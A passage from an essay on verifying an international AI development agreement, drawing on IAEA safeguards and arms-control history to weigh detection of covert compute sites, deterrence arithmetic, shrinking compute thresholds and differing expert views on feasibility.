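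| States in 2025 | Situation | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | Additional Protocol in force, evaluation complete | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use |
| 63 | Additional Protocol in force, evaluation of possible undeclared work still under way | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| 32 | No Additional Protocol in force | Declared material remained in peaceful use |
| 11 | Little or no nuclear material, under old rules that limit the agency's rights | None |

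The 11 states in the last row have an early version of the small quantities protocol, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. It suspends their duty to submit an initial report and some of the IAEA's powers to check. The IAEA says this significantly affects its ability to draw a credible conclusion. It still gave such states a clean finding for 2023, but stopped doing so for 2024. Nothing suggests that these states are hiding anything, but finding nothing is weak evidence of compliance when a verifier has barely searched.

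States benefit from the broader conclusion. The United Arab Emirates received it for the fourth year in a row in 2025, which lets the agency use a more efficient mix of inspections there, according to Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* An AI agreement could offer similar relief to a party that had been open for several years. But the verifier would still need some unexpected checks, because a party could behave well for a few years to earn lighter inspections.

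The agency can also withhold a conclusion without accusing anyone. In June 2025 the head of the IAEA said he could not give assurance that Iran's program was exclusively peaceful until Iran resolved the outstanding questions. In January 2026, with its inspectors unable to visit the damaged facilities, the agency warned Iran that without declarations and access it would be unable to rule out diversion even of declared material (IAEA, 2026). Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable.

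### Detecting a significant violation in time

No arms agreement can be verified with certainty, so governments need another standard for verification. The best known comes from Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator. In 1988 he told the US Senate that verification of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty would be effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

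This standard accepts that a party may get away with small violations. A few extra warheads would hardly change the balance between two countries with more than a thousand each, so a verifier could miss them and still pass the test. It also sets a deadline:

time to detect + time to respond < time until the violation pays off

A site with 100,000 H100s needs nearly ten months to perform 10²⁷ FLOP at 40 percent utilization. If the verifier takes four months to notice the site and two more to confirm what it is, and the other parties take another two to stop the computation, it stops less than two months before it would have finished. In Iran's case, more than six years passed between a public accusation and a formal finding, which would be far too slow to stop such a computation.

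An agreement can give verifiers more time to catch cheating by setting its legal limit well below the level that would be dangerous. Dozens of models above 10²⁴ FLOP already exist, so another of that size would give a cheater little advantage. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could soon break a ban at that level, but it would need decades to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. If only models that large were significant, the verifier would have that long to find the site. But a small site can develop better training methods, which could be significant even if none of its models were.

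Nitze's standard takes the response to a violation for granted. In his January 1961 Foreign Affairs essay, *After Detection: What?*, the RAND strategist Fred Iklé argued that a government considering a violation cares less about whether others will notice than about what they will do next. The injured party may find the evidence ambiguous, its allies may object to a strong response, and its voters may not want to pay for one.

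Governments have often failed to act on violations that everyone could see. In March 1936 German troops openly marched into the Rhineland, which Germany had promised to keep demilitarized, and neither France nor Britain used force. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon thirteen years after the IAEA's board found it in breach.

Much of the research on AI verification does not address how to deter cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, acknowledge that their analysis ends when someone detects a violation, and that they do not say what response would deter violations.

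### When cheating stops paying

Whether an agreement deters a party depends on what that party expects to win and lose. Let G be its gain if it cheats successfully, L its loss if the others catch it, and p the chance that they do. Honest behavior counts as zero. Cheating has a negative expected value if:

(1 − p) × G − p × L < 0

G < p × (G + L)

p > G ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from getting caught is three times the gain from cheating undetected, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is above 25 percent. If the gain is ten times the loss, that chance has to be above 91 percent.

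| Gain compared with loss | Chance of getting caught that makes cheating a losing bet |
|---|---|
| Loss is 10 times the gain | More than 9 percent |
| Loss is 3 times the gain | More than 25 percent |
| Gain and loss are equal | More than 50 percent |
| Gain is 3 times the loss | More than 75 percent |
| Gain is 10 times the loss | More than 91 percent |

A search can therefore deter cheating even if it leaves the verifier far from certain. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a party has a covert project, and a search that would detect 30 percent of such projects finds nothing. The chance falls only to about 15 percent, which few governments would find reassuring. The same search would still deter a party that stood to lose at least two and a half times as much from being caught as it could gain from cheating undetected. If the party has good reason not to cheat,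 the verifier's initial estimate should also have been lower than 20 percent.

But p is not simply the chance of detection. A cheater also keeps its gain if the others notice too late, as in Nitze's test, or notice and do nothing, as Iklé feared. Suppose the verifier detects 80 percent of covert projects, half of them in time, and the other parties act on 60 percent of the timely cases:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24 percent

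That is just below the 25 percent needed when the loss is three times the gain. Better satellites might raise the first figure slightly, but an agreed plan for responding could raise p more. If the parties acted on 90 percent of timely cases instead of 60 percent, p would rise to 36 percent.

False findings weaken deterrence because an honest party then risks punishment too. If the verifier wrongly condemns honest parties with probability a, honesty has an expected cost of a × L, and the condition becomes:

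p > (G + a × L) ÷ (G + L)

If the loss from being caught (L) is three times the gain from cheating, a 5 percent chance of a false finding (a) raises the required probability of detection (p) from 25 to about 29 percent. Harsher penalties can't fully make up for this, because p must exceed a however large L becomes.

The calculation assumes that leaders weigh the odds and know roughly what they are. But a cheater acts on its own guess of p, and it may overrate its ability to keep a secret. L may also be small for a country already under heavy sanctions, however angry the other parties are, because another round would do it little further harm.

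### What a decisive AI lead would be worth

A hundred extra warheads would be of limited value to a large nuclear power. Cheating on an AI agreement could bring a much larger gain if it put one country's AI so far ahead that rivals could never catch up, which might give that country lasting military and economic dominance. If that were worth a hundred times the penalty for cheating, deterring it would require about a 99 percent chance of getting caught, which no known way of searching for small hidden sites can provide.

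A decisive lead could also leave other countries unable to punish the winner. They would have to stop the project before it succeeded, so evidence that arrived afterwards would not deter cheating.

Daley sees the same difficulty at the negotiating stage. He considers an agreement that gives each side warning of the other's large training runs without capping them. Both sides might want this if they expected to keep developing AI and did not think a short lead would last. But if a large lead would bring a durable advantage, the leading country would have no reason to give up its lead by accepting monitoring.

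Even an undetected project might fail, which lowers its expected value. If a decisive lead were worth ten times the penalty but the project had only a 5 percent chance of achieving it, G would be half of L. The chance of getting caught needed to deter cheating would then fall from 91 percent to about 33 percent. Controls on chips can therefore deter cheating even when they don't help find a covert project, because they keep it small. A project with one percent of the world's computing power, which is within the range the AI Futures Project thinks China could divert, would have to overtake rivals that have far more.

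That reasoning is weaker under a complete halt. If all declared projects stop, a slow covert project can eventually overtake them, and its chance of success grows with every year it stays hidden. This is a reason to restrict research as well as training.

People also disagree about whether G is positive at all. Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence built too early could also destroy the country that built it. A leader who shared this view would see little to gain from a secret project. But an agreement has to deter leaders who think the danger is exaggerated or believe their own scientists could control the result.

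### Why the smallest significant violation keeps shrinking

In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. Halving every eight months amounts to a 2.8-fold improvement each year, close to the threefold figure that Barnett cites.

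Suppose the smallest militarily significant model takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train today. At 40 percent utilization, about 80,000 H100s could train it in a year. The table shows how many would be enough later if progress continued at each of the three rates.

| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Halving every 8 months | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 chips | 80,000 chips | 80,000 chips |
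| 1 | 44,000 | 28,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 10,000 | 2,900 |
| 3 | 13,000 | 3,500 | 540 |
| 5 | 4,100 | 440 | 20 |

At the middle rate, the smallest significant site would shrink within two years to about 10,000 chips, roughly the size below which satellite detection becomes unreliable. At the slow rate this would take three and a half years, and at the fast rate 15 months. Faster chips would make it happen sooner.

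The table's lower rows are less certain because the estimates are based on models up to 2023, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue, particularly if an agreement restricts research. A site with a few hundred chips would also benefit less than estimated if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many gains appear only in large training runs.

A verifier could respond by lowering the compute threshold every year, but this would bring more and more owners under the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how much a ban on research would slow the decline.

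Without such adjustments, a party could obey the agreement and still produce a dangerous model. The verifier would correctly report that the training run was under the limit, but the limit would no longer serve its purpose. War on the Rocks treats this as a separate problem from hidden data centers because better detection would not solve it.

Better methods keep reducing the number of chips needed to reach a given level of AI capability. How much this matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. If the parties want to keep a balance between two countries that both go on developing AI, a violation is significant if it puts the cheater ahead. A hidden project would still need a substantial share of the world's chips to do so, because better methods help the declared projects too. If the parties want to stop everyone from building a certain kind of system, the danger begins at a fixed level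 of capability, which a hidden project can reach with fewer chips as methods improve.

### The dispute over feasibility

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, makes the most detailed case that verification can work. They deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centers with little loss, training methods improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover even those uses. They still conclude that a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centers verifiable. This would require special-purpose devices in the data centers and a shared facility that both sides trust, where computers could check sensitive records without revealing them.

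Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of data-center computation as unverifiable now but verifiable after five years of serious work. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armies would not want to expose them.

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for new devices. This would be quicker, but each country would have to let a rival's auditors see some of its most valuable technology. The audits would also miss any project that a government ran outside those companies.

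| Source | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Rules for data centers could be verifiable within a few years | Special-purpose devices can check what chips do while protecting secrets |
| Baker and colleagues | Verification could work if research succeeds | Six largely independent layers can cover for one another |
| AI Frontiers | A slowdown could be verifiable now | Auditors can do the work without new technology |
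| Scher and colleagues | Development should halt even though some covert projects may escape detection | An open race toward superintelligence would be more dangerous |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | Known and newly made chips are controllable, but hidden ones become impossible to find as thresholds fall | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| War on the Rocks | It is uncertain whether any arrangement would satisfy both sides | Solving one verification problem can make another worse |
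| Panda and McKeon | Politics has been a bigger obstacle than technology | Fear of the worst case can make any remaining doubt seem unacceptable |

Some of these positions conflict less than they seem to. Harack and colleagues mainly ask whether a state can prove what its computers did, while Koopmanschap and Barten ask whether anyone can find computers that a state has not admitted to having. A state might be able to prove what its declared computers did even if nobody could find its undeclared ones. In that case, as Koopmanschap and Barten put it, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". They nevertheless advise against putting most research into detection, because progress may be easier on the other problems.

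Aaron Scher helped write both the optimistic report and the draft treaty, so the two views are compatible. The case for a halt requires only that a world with a few small covert projects be safer than one with several large open ones, so verification need not be perfect. Someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely or easy to control would reject that comparison however good the verification was.

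Daley's objection, that verification problems make one another worse, is harder to reconcile with the optimists' view. Filtering the data to protect a rival's secrets leaves some doubt, which leads to demands for more data. Harack and colleagues expect privacy-protecting computation to break this cycle, but Daley considers that unproven. Engineers could settle part of this disagreement by building the devices and letting experts from both governments attack them.

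Panda and McKeon are concerned about the standard of certainty that governments apply. The worse the possible consequences of a technology, the harder it is for officials to set aside extreme scenarios, and American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival has a covert project. A search that finds nothing would reduce that suspicion to 1 percent only if the search method detects 96 percent of such projects. Reducing it to 0.1 percent would require a detection rate of 99.6 percent. A government that insists on 0.1 percent will probably never sign an agreement, and it will then know even less about what its rival is doing.

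Avoiding worst-case standards is good advice when a missed violation would be bad but tolerable, such as a few extra warheads. The advice is harder to follow if a single missed project could be decisive, because even a 1 percent chance of missing one would then matter a great deal. Governments would still have to compare that chance with the risk of having no agreement.

Some of the missing numbers could come from joint experiments. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured an explosion at each, which let them compare their methods before they relied on them. For AI, each country could set up a practice cluster of agreed size on its own territory for the other to try to find. After a few dozen trials with clusters of different sizes, both sides would be able to estimate how often a search succeeds.
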